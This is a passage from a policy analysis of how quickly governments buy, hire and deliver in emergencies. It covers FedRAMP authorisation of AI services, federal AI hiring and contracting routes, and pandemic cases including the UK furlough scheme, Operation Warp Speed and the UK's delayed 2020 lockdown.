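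FedRAMP's reviews got faster partly because reviewers checked less. By FedRAMP's own account, its board told them to make sure that agencies had the information to judge a risk, instead of trying to eliminate every risk themselves. This may have been sensible, but it leaves more of the judgement to the agencies. FedRAMP also moved nearly all its staff onto the backlog. GSA credited the improvement to FedRAMP 20x, a new process that relies on automated evidence instead of long documents, but that explains less, because only 13 authorisations came through 20x in fiscal year 2025, against 131 through the old process.

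FedRAMP had hoped to open 20x to all applicants by the end of March 2026. In June, its *Propelling Change* (2026) set the opening dates at 3 and 31 August, depending on the class of service, and said the old process would stop taking new applications in June 2027.

ChatGPT Enterprise had about as much official help as a product can get, and OpenAI still announced its "Moderate" security authorisation eight months after FedRAMP's priority scheme for AI began. In August 2025, GSA reported an agreement with OpenAI for government-wide use. The same month, it gave priority in the FedRAMP process to AI services that could meet the requirements within two months (GSA, 2025). FedRAMP put ChatGPT Enterprise first on the list and planned to authorise it at the less strict "Low" level in early November. The pilot for the Moderate level began on 18 November and produced its first authorisations on 6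 March 2026 (FedRAMP, 2026). OpenAI announced its own on 27 April (OpenAI, 2026).

That wait is as long as the longest estimate of the open-weight lag. Agencies still had some access in the meantime, since OpenAI had announced ChatGPT Gov, a separate version they could run in their existing Microsoft cloud. But a less favoured product would probably have taken longer.

For AI services, how FedRAMP handles updates may matter more than how quickly it approves the first version. A software industry group estimated in 2023 that approval of a significant change took 4 to 12 months, by which time a newer model would usually have replaced the one under review. FedRAMP has begun to let providers notify agencies of such changes instead of asking permission. If adding a new model requires only this notice, agencies can use it almost immediately, though perhaps before anyone in government has tested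 it.

The agency must also give its own authorisation to operate the tool before staff can use it. FedRAMP's figures leave out the time this takes.

### Hiring someone who understands it

A shortage of technical experts also slows purchasing. Officials at all five agencies that GAO interviewed said they had too little access to such experts. VA staff struggled to write criteria for comparing bids on a system to support benefits decisions. Staff buying a network-monitoring tool for the government's cybersecurity agency reported delays because they lacked data scientists and security experts. FedRAMP called hiring its biggest risk in September 2025, when a federal hiring freeze prevented it from filling nearly ten vacancies.

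The US federal government took an average of 101 days to hire someone in fiscal year 2023, against a target of 80, according to the Office of Personnel Management. A top-secret clearance took about eight months on average in early 2025. The two periods can overlap, and a recruit with an interim clearance can sometimes start earlier. Still, by the time an expert gets full access to classified evidence about a new model, an open-weight equivalent may already be available to everyone.

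Pay is another obstacle. In 2025 the maximum salary on the ordinary federal pay scale was $195,200, and bonuses could bring total pay to no more than $250,600. The America First Policy Institute compares federal pay with a median of over $500,000 for software engineers at AI companies. The Office of Personnel Management can lift the cap for posts it designates as critical.

Conflict-of-interest rules may deter the most knowledgeable candidates even more. Federal employees generally can't work on matters that affect a company whose shares they own, so an engineer from an AI developer may have to sell most of her equity to join the government. The rule makes sense, because she might help decide whether her former employer's model is too dangerous to release.

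Agencies can already skip most of the usual ranking rules when hiring for technical AI roles, because OPM has allowed direct hiring for them through 2028. The institute concedes that attracting good candidates is harder than selecting them. However, the US Tech Force, a programme announced in December 2025 that places technologists in agencies for one or two years, received over 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month for a planned cohort of 1,000. That suggests many technologists would accept government pay for a while, although it doesn't show how many know how to investigate a frontier model.

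### Borrowing experts in a crisis

Agencies can also bring in outsiders temporarily. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Building AI Surge Capacity* examines whether they could do so quickly enough in a national security crisis involving AI. It considers seven possible crises, including AI-run attacks on infrastructure and the use of a model to design a biological agent. It finds that the government has some capable teams, but they are often small and overstretched, and that most of the relevant expertise is outside government.

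The study looks at several existing ways for agencies to bring in experts. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets an agency borrow staff from universities, non-profits and federally funded research centres. Agencies can also appoint experts and consultants for short periods, or use "Schedule A" to hire outside the competitive process. The study concludes that these options could work in principle, but that hiring delays, clearances and conflict-of-interest restrictions make them too slow for a crisis in which days matter.

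Its main proposal is a National AI Reserve Corps, a pool of experts who would get their clearances in advance and join the government when a crisis begins. It recommends "zero-hour" contracts that an agency could activate immediately, and an inventory of the AI security experts the government already has. It also calls for broader powers to hire from companies, quicker clearances with more consistent standards, and better recruiters.

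The reserve, the inventory and the standby contracts seem the most useful for a response window of a few months, because they let the government do the slow work before an emergency. They would help less with conflicts of interest, since many reservists would work for the companies whose models had caused the emergency. The government would need to decide beforehand who may work on which cases. The number of days each person can serve would matter too. The America First Policy Institute proposes a similar reserve of special government employees, who can keep their private jobs but may work for the government for at most 130 days a year, which is enough for one crisis but perhaps not for a second in the same year.

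### Four faster ways to buy

US law gives agencies several ways to shorten a purchase, each of which removes a different part of the wait.

| Route | What it shortens | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency exception | The competition between sellers | Funding, price negotiation, security authorisation |
| Other transaction agreement | Most of the standard contracting procedure | Funding, security authorisation, the need for expert buyers |
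| Contract with unfinished terms | The negotiation before work begins | Funding, choice of seller, the final negotiation |
| Advance framework contract | Most of the time from solicitation to award | Security authorisation, needs the framework doesn't cover |

An agency can invoke the *urgency exception* when waiting for a competition would seriously harm the government, and it can write its justification after the award. But it then gives up much of the benefit of competition. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Noncompetitive Federal Contract Awards*, the benefits include limiting cost growth and maintaining public trust that merit decides who wins.

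Skipping competition may also save little time. In fiscal year 2022, the Defense Department's uncompeted awards took a median of 35 days, slightly longer than the 31 days for competed ones. Among new stand-alone contracts worth $50 million or more, uncompeted awards were faster that year, taking 207 days (nearly seven months) compared with 262 for competed ones, but they had been slower the year before. These figures cover every reason for skipping competition, so emergency awards may be faster.

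*Other transaction agreements* are largely exempt from federal purchasing regulations. The Defense Department used them in July 2025 for deals worth up to $200 million each with four leading AI companies. These agreements appeal to firms that don't want to adopt the government's accounting rules or hand over intellectual property. GAO warns that they reduce accountability and transparency, and many civilian agencies have no authority to use them.

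Under a *letter contract*, work starts before the government and the seller agree on final terms, which they normally settle within about six months. Until then, the government pays the seller's costs, so the seller has less reason to control them.

An *advance framework contract* is the clearest way to save time, but only if it is in place when the crisis begins. Setting one up takes a median of 179 days, so a government that starts after a capability shock will use up most of an eight-month window before it can place an order. US agencies already seem to be moving towards such contracts. Bloomberg Government's *IT Buying Consolidation Slows Use of Governmentwide Contracts* (2026) found that agencies made new awards more slowly in fiscal year 2025 and spent more on established contracts.

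The terms of an existing contract may not suit a new need. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) wanted an AI tool to help communities plan for disasters, but a new contract would have taken too long to meet its deadlines. FEMA met them by using an existing contract, but then couldn't require the seller to test the tool after the award, which left the agency with less power to improve it.

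### Mine-resistant vehicles

In February 2005, Marine commanders in western Iraq made an urgent request for 1,169 mine-resistant vehicles, whose V-shaped hulls deflect blasts from below. Manufacturers already made such vehicles, but the Marine Corps relied on armoured Humvees instead. The Defense Department's inspector general later criticised officials for failing to act on the request.

In January 2007 the US Defense Department gave nine companies framework contracts for mine-resistant vehicles. In May the defense secretary, Robert Gates, made the vehicles the department's highest purchasing priority, which soon gave their manufacturers first claim on scarce materials such as steel. Congress supplied the money. About 1,500 vehicles were in Iraq by the end of the year, and the department eventually bought more than 27,000 for over $40 billion.

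The department saved time by choosing proven designs, buying several models at once and testing them while the factories were already producing more. But this meant troops had to maintain a mixed fleet, and the first models were too heavy for many Afghan roads, so the department ordered a lighter one in 2009.

Gates's decision came 27 months after the Marines' request, and getting a substantial number of vehicles to Iraq took about eight more. The contracting system could move very quickly once somebody with enough authority demanded it. But the programme, like the rescue of HealthCare.gov, needed attention from top officials, who can give that attention to only a few projects at once.

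### Protective equipment

In spring 2020, as countries competed for masks, gowns and gloves, the UK's health department used emergency powers to buy them without competitive bidding. It also set up a high-priority lane for suppliers recommended by ministers, members of Parliament and senior officials. The National Audit Office found that about one in ten suppliers in this lane won a contract, compared with fewer than one in a hundred outside it. In 2022 the High Court ruled the preferential treatment unlawful, although it thought the suppliers in that case would probably have won their contracts anyway.

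In its accounts for 2020–21 the department wrote off £8.7 billion of the £12.1 billion it had spent on protective equipment that year.

| Reason for the loss | Amount |
|---|---|
| Market prices fell after the purchase | £4.7 billion |
| Unsuitable for use in the health service | £2.6 billion |
| More than the health service would use | £0.75 billion |
| Defective | £0.67 billion |

Better checks might have saved much of the £3.3 billion spent on unsuitable and defective stock. The price losses are harder to blame on careless buying, since any country that needed masks that spring had to pay the going price. A larger stockpile, bought before the pandemic, would have let the department buy less when prices peaked.

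Both governments relaxed their normal procedures, with very different results. The Americans bought from a handful of manufacturers and could measure what a blast did to a hull. The British had to choose among thousands of offers, many from companies that had never sold medical equipment. An agency buying AI defences just after a capability shock might be closer to the British position, with many unfamiliar sellers and no time to test their claims.

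### Rules or habits?

People who want faster government purchasing disagree about what to fix, and some blame the rules. VA's leaders attribute part of their two-year wait to market research requirements, and the Pentagon can't merge its budget categories without Congress. An adviser at the US customs agency told MeriTalk that the recent rewrite of the federal purchasing regulations makes "agile procurement" possible for the first time.

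Others think officials are slower than the rules require. Under a 1994 law, agencies are already supposed to prefer commercial products, which are usually quicker to buy. Yet in April 2026 the White House budget office ordered agencies to report every non-commercial award from a recent six-month period and justify the largest, according to Washington Technology's *OMB seeks details from agencies on their commercial buying, or lack thereof* (2026). In GovCIO Media & Research's *Trump Orders Spark Government-Wide Acquisition Overhaul*, a GSA official said government can be so focused on process that the mission becomes secondary.

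The Army takes a median of 247 days to award research and development contracts and the Navy takes 102, though both work under the same federal regulations. The Army is faster than the Navy at buying weapons, so neither service is slower at everything, and the gap in research contracts may arise because they buy different kinds of research. An Air Force contracting team in Okinawa cut its lead times by 30%, according to an award citation from the Federal Acquisition Institute, but awards go to teams that succeeded.

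FedRAMP's backlog is better evidence that habits matter, because reviews became much faster while most applications still went through the old process. But effort alone didn't cause the improvement, since the board also changed what it expected of reviewers and the White House had issued a new policy.

Rules also shape contracting officers' habits. Mondaq's *GAO sustains protest over unreasonable response times in RFQ amendments* describes how GAO ruled against the US Army Corps of Engineers for giving bidders unreasonably little time to respond. Contracting officers who hear of such a case have good reason to allow more time than the law requires, since losing a protest is worse for them than waiting a few extra weeks.

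Agencies could probably make small and medium purchases much faster without any new law. A minister or agency head can order them to do so within days of a shock, but changing budget categories or bidders' protest rights takes legislation.

### The gap in government use of AI

Slow buying and hiring also leave officials less familiar with AI before a crisis. Vaintrob (2025), in *The AI Adoption Gap*, argues that the US government is falling behind the private sector in adopting AI. Private-sector job ads were four times as likely as public-sector ones to involve AI, and the Defense Department held 70–90% of federal AI contracts, leaving few for the civilian agencies that would handle most non-military emergencies. She expects the gap to grow because, as AI improves faster, the same delay puts agencies further behind.

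Her evidence predates both the FedRAMP reforms and GSA's agreements with the leading AI companies, so the gap may be narrower now. Federal agencies also reported more than twice as many uses of AI in 2024 as in 2023. That count is a poor measure of how much they rely on AI, because a small chatbot and a system that helps decide veterans' benefits may each count as one use.

Vaintrob's most important argument is that if agencies wait, a crisis could push them into adopting powerful systems all at once, with less testing and less bargaining power over suppliers. She also acknowledges that moving too fast now is dangerous, since early adoption could make the government dependent on companies it is supposed to oversee.

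She suggests preparing emergency teams of AI experts who could join agencies at short notice. The experts would still need clearances, and each agency would need someone who knows its data and old systems well enough to tell them what the new tool might break.

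## When have governments delivered something new within weeks or months?

Famous fast projects are poor evidence about governments in general, because people forget the slow ones. Pairing each success with a failure from the same emergency reduces that bias, and the COVID-19 pandemic provides two pairs. In spring 2020 the UK's tax authority began paying the wages of idle workers within six weeks, while US states struggled to pay unemployment benefits. That year the US health department also helped get a vaccine authorised in seven months, after one of its agencies shipped a diagnostic test that didn't work.

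### The UK furlough scheme

On 20 March 2020 the UK government announced that it would pay 80% of the wages of staff whose employers put them on temporary leave, or furlough, up to £2,500 a month each. Ministers wanted HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, to open the scheme for claims by the end of April, and it opened on 20 April. According to the National Audit Office's *Implementing employment support schemes in response to the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020), HMRC's IT staff built it in four weeks. They said a major project normally took them 18 to 21 months, and a small one 8 to 13 months.

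HMRC could work this fast because it already had the hardest part, a record of employers, their employees and what each employee earned. Since 2013, employers have reported each employee's pay through a system called Real Time Information, usually on or before payday. HMRC had to add a claims website, fraud checks and a way to pay the money out. To qualify, employees had to be in the payroll records by 19 March, the day before the announcement, so a fraudster couldn't invent a workforce after hearing about the scheme.

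HMRC also avoided most of the delays in purchasing and authorisation. It used an existing supplier contract, put one senior official in charge and copied management arrangements from its Brexit work. Policy staff designed the rules alongside the people who would have to operate them. The legal work continued while HMRC built the scheme. Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act on 25 March, and the Treasury gave HMRC its formal direction on 15 April, five days before the launch. The head of HMRC accepted responsibility for the scheme on verbal advice, and the written advice came after the announcement. HMRC didn't get powers to recover overpayments until July.

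More than 140,000 firms applied in the first eight hours (Horti, 2020, *Firms flood government's furlough scheme with applications for more than one million*). By midnight HMRC had received 185,000 claims covering 1.3 million employees, and three days later over 500,000 employers had claimed for nearly 4 million employees, according to Tax Journal. Personnel Today's *Thousands apply for wage grants on furlough portal's first day* mentions crashes, a wrong cut-off date and a calculator that gave incorrect results. But the first employers had their money by 28 April, and HMRC processed 99.5% of claims within three working days.

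The scheme ran until September 2021 and supported 11.7 million jobs. Unemployment peaked at just over 5%, half the rate the official forecaster had predicted in July 2020, although that forecast assumed the support would end that October.

### Money that went to the wrong people

HMRC's *Error and fraud in the COVID-19 schemes* (2023) estimates that error and fraud made up 5.1% of the final net cost of £69.2 billion, or about £3.5 billion, with a likely range of 3.0% to 7.8%. The 5.1% estimate is at the low end of the 5% to 10% HMRC had planned for, and well below its first published estimate of 8.7% for 2020–21. Random checks found very little organised crime. The most common problem was employers claiming for staff who were still working.

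That kind of fraud is hard to detect because the employer and the employee may both prefer to keep quiet. In a survey for the National Audit Office, 9% of furloughed people admitted working at their employer's request when the rules forbade it. In *Delivery of employment support schemes in response to the Covid-19 pandemic* (2022), the National Audit Office criticised HMRC for extrapolating from surveys of the scheme's first few months, and thought it unlikely that anyone would ever know the true figure. HMRC has since made a second round of random checks, but it still relies partly on surveys to estimate what the checks miss.

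Some of the losses came from legal claims. About 3.7% of the jobs claimed for between March and October 2020 were in firms whose turnover had not fallen and which said they would have survived without redundancies anyway. If the claims for those jobs were typical in size, they cost £1.5 billion. Unlike most comparable countries, the UK did not require employers to show a fall in turnover.

Relying on payroll records also left out an estimated 1.1 million people, who couldn't get furlough pay for all or most of their income because HMRC had no data to check their claims against. They included contractors who were between jobs in March and company directors who paid themselves in dividends.

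HMRC's other big scheme that spring, for the self-employed, shows how much the data mattered. Self-employed people file a tax return once a year, so HMRC had to base grants on profits from 2018–19 and earlier. The scheme opened on 13 May, also ahead of schedule, but it excluded about 200,000 people who had become self-employed after 2018–19. By HMRC's own analysis, it also paid £3.5 billion, or 18% of the value of the first three grants, to people whose turnover would have risen anyway. HMRC had originally planned to collect quarterly figures from the self-employed by April 2019, but by 2020 it had postponed this until 2023.

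### US states in the same months

On 27 March 2020 Congress created three unemployment programmes in the CARES Act and left the states to run them. The table comes from a survey in the U.S. Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *COVID-19* (2021), which counts territories and the District of Columbia as states.

| Programme | Average days from the law to a state's first payment |
|---|---|
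| $600 a week on top of other benefits | 25 |
| Benefits for the self-employed and others who don't usually qualify | 38 |
| Up to 13 more weeks for people whose benefits had run out | 50 |

The fastest state started a programme in 3 days and the slowest took 111. The UK's first furlough money arrived 39 days after the announcement, so by this measure it was no faster than the average state. The difference came after the first payments. The U.S. Department of Labor Office of Inspector General checked 12 high-risk states against the usual standard of paying 87% of claimants within 21 days. On the programme for the self-employed, nine missed the standard and the other three couldn't supply usable data. News reports described people who lost their homes while they waited. The 12 states may have done worse than most, but a first payment is weak evidence that a system can cope with millions more.

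The states also had a harder job. Between late March and the start of August, about 57 million workers filed new claims, compared with 11 million in all of 2019. HMRC dealt with 1.3 million employers, each of which could claim for its whole staff at once and then paid them through its normal payroll. Some of the British success therefore came from a design that didn't require workers to apply individually.

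Old software made the states' job even harder. New Jersey's governor publicly appealed for programmers who knew COBOL, a computer language from 1959. States with modernised systems started the extra weeks of benefits 15 days sooner, on average, than states still planning to modernise, and started the programme for the self-employed 8 days sooner. These gains were useful but much smaller than the gap between the fastest and slowest states. State officials also blamed staff shortages and unclear federal guidance. The 12 high-risk states employed an average of 816 people on unemployment insurance before the crisis, and by July they had 1,539, plus 1,444 contract staff, many of them new to the work.

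States with modernised systems were no faster at paying the $600 supplement. Legislators had wanted to replace each worker's lost wages, but they chose a flat amount partly because the Labor Department advised that many state systems couldn't calculate individual top-ups quickly. Adding the same amount to every payment was much easier. The $600 was roughly the difference between the average wage and the average benefit, so it was about right for an average worker and too much for anyone on low pay. Most recipients got more than they had earned at work. The UK government could promise 80% of wages because HMRC had everyone's payroll data.

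The states' speed also led to fraud. Self-employed applicants could certify their own eligibility, and the U.S. Department of Labor Office of Inspector General (2020) issued an alert about this on 26 May. But 40% of the states that responded to its later survey had not made all the required checks against other records. The inspector general reached an early figure of $39.2 billion in improper payments by assuming a rate of 10% on the money drawn down by January 2021. GAO later estimated that fraud alone took $100 billion to $135 billion, or 11% to 15% of all pandemic unemployment benefits. The UK's 5.1% includes honest mistakes, so the gap in fraud rates is wider than these percentages suggest.

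But the two governments were also helping different people. The UK turned away many workers whose claims it couldn't check, while the US accepted such claims and lost a lot of money to impostors. Neither found a way to pay people quickly and accurately when it had no data on them.

A third case suggests that data matter more than the age of the software. The CARES Act also gave most Americans a one-off payment of up to $1,200. The Internal Revenue Service sent the first payments about two weeks after the law passed, although its main taxpayer database dates from the 1960s. The agency had recent tax returns, often with bank details, for most of the people it needed to pay. Its records of deaths were less complete, and by the end of April it had sent nearly 1.1 million payments to dead people.

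### Seven years of preparation that nobody planned

Real Time Information, which HMRC introduced in 2013, was the biggest change to payroll taxation since 1944. It was meant to collect tax more accurately and to supply earnings data for Universal Credit, a new welfare benefit. According to HMRC's *Real Time Information Programme Post Implementation Review report*, the programme cost HMRC £307 million and employers another £292 million in one-off costs. Many small firms complained that it was a burden.

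HMRC had a poor record with payroll systems at the time. It had delayed the previous system twice, and that system cost £389 million, according to ITPro's *HMRC delays leave 18.2 million unresolved tax cases*. The National Audit Office's *HM Revenue and Customs 2012-13 accounts* reports that HMRC gave up an estimated £953 million in tax and finished clearing its oldest cases only in December 2012, a few months before the new system began.

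Without Real Time Information, HMRC would have had to run the furlough scheme on old annual records, as it did with the scheme for the self-employed. The four weeks of work in 2020 therefore depended on a programme that had taken years and was not designed for a pandemic. The UK's pandemic plans covered public health but included little about the economy.

Other countries' experience also strengthens the case for having a scheme ready. The National Audit Office compared the UK with nine countries and found that most had opened their job support sooner, which makes the speed of the UK's furlough scheme less remarkable. Eight of the nine already had some kind of scheme they could adapt. Germany and France, for example, had long paid firms to shorten hours during a recession instead of sacking people.

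By contrast, HM Treasury's *Pursuing Recoveries and Preventing Reoccurrence* (2025) found that the UK's safeguards against pandemic fraud were weakest where officials had to start from nothing, with new delivery structures or novel measures. Its examples include the emergency buying of protective equipment, and loans to small businesses whose owners certified their own eligibility. Tom Hayhoe, whom the government appointed to investigate the fraud, estimated in the report that the government had lost £10.9 billion to fraud and error across all its COVID-19 spending and had recovered £1.8 billion.

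### Operation Warp Speed

The success in the second pair was a scientific programme, Operation Warp Speed. The Trump administration announced it on 15 May 2020, aiming to have the first doses of a COVID-19 vaccine by January 2021. Vaccines usually take about ten years to develop, and the fastest until then, for mumps, had taken about four. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 11 December 2020 and Moderna's a week later.

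A company normally tests a vaccine on a few dozen people, then on hundreds, then on tens of thousands, stopping between trials to study the results and raise money. It builds large factories only after it knows the vaccine works. Under Warp Speed, these steps overlapped. Moderna and Pfizer both began their largest trials on 27 July, before they had complete results from the smaller ones, and manufacturing started while the trials were running.

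The overlap put money at risk, because if a vaccine failed, the government would have paid for a factory and millions of useless doses. Each final trial still had at least 30,000 participants, and the FDA insisted on about two months of safety data after the last dose for at least half of them. Unlike the states' unemployment offices, which had weakened their checks to move faster, Warp Speed saved time mostly by spending money.

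Some of that money was wasted. In early 2021, a contractor contaminated a batch at its Baltimore factory, which the government had reserved for two of the vaccines. Congressional investigators later found that nearly 400 million doses had gone to waste because of problems there. The spending was still worth it to avoid a few more months of the pandemic.

The programme also backed six vaccines, two for each of three technologies. If each candidate has a chance *p* of working, and the candidates succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one of *n* will work is

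1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each vaccine candidate has an independent 30% chance of working, backing six gives an 88% chance of at least one vaccine. The real advantage was smaller, since all six trained the immune system to recognise the same viral protein and could have failed together. Backing several was still useful, because only three of the six had US authorisation by the end of February 2021. A fourth got it in July 2022, and the other two never did.

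Moncef Slaoui, who had run vaccine research at a large drug company, made the scientific decisions with his advisers. General Gustave Perna, the US Army's head of supply, managed production and distribution. They could settle questions that would otherwise have gone back and forth between the health and defence departments. The government also used its emergency powers to give vaccine makers first claim on scarce materials.

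It is uncertain how much of the speed was due to Warp Speed. Pfizer, which finished first, took no federal money for development, but the government had ordered 100 million doses for $1.95 billion, payable only if the vaccine was authorised. Moderna depended far more on the government, which spent about $2.5 billion on its vaccine and first 100 million doses. The autumn wave of infections also sped up the trials, because researchers couldn't judge a vaccine until enough participants had caught the virus.

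Both companies also drew on earlier research, as HMRC had drawn on its payroll system. Their vaccines use *messenger RNA* (mRNA), a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein, in this case a harmless piece of the virus. No company had brought an mRNA vaccine to market before, but in 2005 two researchers had shown how to alter mRNA so that the body would not attack it. Others had spent years working out how to get it into cells, and scientists studying an earlier coronavirus had found a way to hold the key protein in the right shape. After Chinese scientists published the new virus's genome in January 2020, Moderna and government scientists settled on a design within days, and the first volunteer received an injection on 16 March.

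Distribution was slower. Officials had talked of vaccinating 20 million people by the end of December, but fewer than 3 million had received a dose by then. The states had to organise the vaccinations and had little money to do so at first.

### The test that failed in February

A few months before Warp Speed, another part of the health department, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), had failed at what looked like an easier task. CDC designed a test for the virus within days of seeing the genome and used it to confirm the first US case in January. The FDA authorised the test on 4 February, and CDC sent kits to state and local public health laboratories.

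Within days, many of the laboratories reported that the kits gave positive results for samples that contained no virus. CDC scientists later found that one component was contaminated and another was badly designed. On 26 February, CDC told the laboratories that they could leave out the most troublesome part of the kit, which had never been necessary. The episode caused a delay of about three weeks.

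Faults in new tests are unsurprising, but this one did so much damage because most laboratories had no other test to use. University and hospital laboratories can normally design tests for their own patients without asking the FDA, but the declaration of a health emergency meant they needed its authorisation. Some already had working tests, but the FDA didn't let them go ahead until 29 February. South Korea had met test manufacturers in January and authorised its first commercial test on 4 February, the same day the FDA authorised CDC's. By the end of the month, South Korea had tested tens of thousands of people, while CDC had tested a few hundred.

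Even with working kits, CDC would have missed many infections because it was offering tests mainly to people who had been to China or had met a known case. Nobody can say how many cases resulted from the three weeks without working kits, and it is also unclear whether officials would have acted on better numbers.

### What differed within the pairs

Five conditions might explain the fast deliveries: a system already running, usable data, money committed before the result was certain, clear authority, and earlier research. The table shows how far each case met them.

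| Condition | UK furlough scheme | US state benefits | Warp Speed | CDC's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running system | Payroll reporting | Yes, but often old and too small | Drug companies' trials and some factories | Public health laboratories |
| Usable data | Nearly all employees | Poor for the self-employed | Virus genome | Virus genome |
| Early money | Yes | Yes | Yes, for six candidates | For one test |
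| Clear authority | One tax authority | Divided between Washington and the states | Two leaders with one goal | Clear for each agency, but not for testing as a whole |
| Earlier research | Little needed | Little needed | Decades | Decades |

The two governments in the first pair differed in data and authority rather than money, since both had committed huge sums within a week or so. In the second pair, the vaccine and the test started from the same genome and from decades of research, and CDC's early work was very quick. The clearest difference is that Warp Speed had alternatives when a candidate failed, whereas CDC had none.

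A clear chain of command speeds up a bad plan as much as a good one, unless someone in it is responsible for noticing that the plan isn't working. The FDA had undisputed power over tests in February, and it used that power to stop laboratories that could have helped.

The first pair suggests that a health ministry worried about AI-run attacks could prepare by keeping an up-to-date list of which hospital runs which software. In a crisis, that list would probably save more time than a faster way to buy scanners, just as the payroll records saved HMRC more time than any shortcut in its coding. The second pair suggests paying for two or three defences at once and letting hospitals use their own in the meantime.

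### Would a poor IT record have predicted this?

In March 2020, ministers allowed 41 days, to the end of April, to open the furlough scheme. A forecaster who applied the typical 24% delay for public IT projects would have predicted an opening around 10 May, and HMRC's own history might have suggested a longer delay. HMRC finished on 20 April, 20 days before the forecast date.

The forecast fails mainly because it is based on the wrong kind of project. HMRC was adding a fairly small service to a system that had worked for seven years, and a month or two may be ordinary for such projects. HMRC normally takes 8 to 13 months for a small project, but that includes time for business cases and approvals, which it skipped in 2020.

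The states' records were a better guide, since states with the oldest systems were slower on two of the three programmes. For the two scientific projects, an IT record would have been almost useless as a guide. The health department, which helped to run Warp Speed, had seen HealthCare.gov fail and be repaired seven years earlier. CDC's test failed despite the agency's worldwide reputation for laboratory work. But the government had trouble with software again when the vaccination campaign needed it. CDC spent $44 million on a system for booking appointments and recording doses, and many states refused to use it or gave it up.

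A poor IT record therefore seems to predict trouble with large new IT systems, but not much else. A government with such a record still has good reason to choose a response that doesn't need a large new system.

### How much can four cases prove?

Four cases can't establish a general rule. If each of the five conditions is either present or absent, there are 32 possible combinations, and four cases cover at most four of them, so many different theories would fit. The pairs are also imperfectly matched. The UK has one tax authority while the US has more than fifty unemployment systems, and a vaccine and a diagnostic test are different products. All four cases come from a single emergency in two rich countries, and the response had the attention of presidents and prime ministers and almost unlimited money. An AI advance whose damage is hard to see may not get that attention or money.

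The broader comparisons behind the cases are more persuasive than the cases themselves. Auditors compared nine countries' job schemes with the UK's, and another comparison covered some fifty states with newer and older software. Both suggest that having a working system beforehand saves time. But these are only correlations, since a state that modernises its software may be better run in other ways.

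Whichever cases are chosen, a virus also differs from an AI model in how quickly it changes. The vaccine makers had a fixed target in 2020. The genome they read that January was still close enough to the virus circulating in December for the vaccines to prevent about 95% of illness in trials. When the virus changed a lot, with the Omicron variant in November 2021, the US took nine months to authorise an updated vaccine, even though the technology and factories were ready.

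AI capabilities may change while a government is still preparing its response. Warp Speed took 210 days from its announcement to the first authorisation. If time horizons double every four months, they would more than triple in that time, and the leading model might change about four times. A defence built against one model's method of attack could be out of date before it was ready. A hospital that can install any software fix within a day is better placed, because that ability stays useful whichever model finds the next flaw.

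## Why do governments act late on warnings, and what does a false alarm cost?

HMRC delivered the furlough scheme in four weeks, but it started work only when ministers decided, in March 2020, to pay people's wages. By then the government's scientific advisers had been meeting about the virus for eight weeks. A public inquiry has reconstructed how the UK spent those weeks. Even fast delivery can come too late if the decision is slow. The United States made the opposite mistake in 1976, when it vaccinated more than 40 million people against an epidemic that never came.

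### Eight weeks of warnings

*Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025) is the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's report on political decision-making in the pandemic. Heather Hallett, the retired judge who wrote it, concludes that the governments in London, Edinburgh, Cardiff and Belfast all did "too little, too late". Most of the table below follows her executive summary, which East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025) reprints. SAGE is the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies, and COBR is the UK government's crisis committee.

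| Date in 2020 | What officials knew | What the UK government did |
|---|---|---|
| 22 January | The virus had spread beyond China | SAGE held a first, precautionary meeting |
| Mid-February | The first UK cases had appeared | Neither COBR nor the Cabinet met during the school holidays |
| 2 March | Italy's outbreak was escalating | The Prime Minister, Boris Johnson, chaired COBR for the first time |
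| 3 March | 39 official UK cases | Published a plan to contain the virus, then delay it |
| 10 March | Probably 5,000 to 10,000 UK cases | Kept to the plan |
| 13 March | Far more cases than expected; hospitals would not cope | Told people with symptoms to stay at home for seven days |
| 16–20 March | London could run out of intensive care beds within 15 days | Advised social distancing, then closed schools, pubs and restaurants |
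| 23 March | Cases were doubling every three to four days; almost 300 people had died | Announced a compulsory lockdown |

Ministers had also heard that in a reasonable worst-case scenario the virus would infect up to 80% of the population. Hallett calls February "a lost month" and criticises ministers for not seeing that this scenario was becoming more likely.

She describes 13 March as a watershed, but the advice from that day is calmer in tone. *SAGE 15 minutes* (2020) reported that the data were five to seven days old and that the UK might be further into the epidemic than the scientists had thought. They still expected broadly the same trajectory and time to peak. A minister who read only those minutes might not have realised that the plan had failed.

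SAGE could only advise ministers, who made the decision. The lockdown regulations for England took effect on 26 March under a 1984 public health act, which ministers could have used weeks earlier. Most of the delay therefore came before the authorisation step.

Some of the delay came from the scientific advice. Until mid-March, SAGE recommended holding restrictions back until closer to the peak. The chief medical officer, Chris Whitty, and the chief scientific adviser, Patrick Vallance, worried that the public would tire of restrictions. Hallett found that this idea of "behavioural fatigue" had no basis in behavioural science.

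### What a week cost

Hallett accepts that the lockdown should have started a week earlier. That would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*. The executive summary that East Devon Watch reprints puts the reduction at 48% of deaths in the first wave. Neither summary gives a margin of error. The figure comes from a model by Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London (Knock and colleagues, 2021). The team estimated that an earlier lockdown would have cut deaths from 48,600 to 25,600 (plausible range 15,900 to 38,400). It could therefore have prevented between about 10,000 and 33,000 deaths.

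To get this estimate, the team fitted a model to data on cases, hospital patients and deaths, then shifted the lockdown's effect a week earlier. This assumes that people would have obeyed as readily on 16 March, when far fewer had died. The calculation also stops on 1 July. Some of the people an earlier lockdown would have saved might have caught the virus the following winter, though by then doctors had better treatments and the first vaccines.

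The Oxford academics Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson accuse the Covid Inquiry of presenting speculative modelling as settled fact, according to GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*. A critic in UnHerd (2025) complains that the Inquiry ignored peer-reviewed research on lockdowns and mortality. Heneghan and Jefferson's complaint is fair, though any estimate of how many people would have died under different decisions requires some kind of model.

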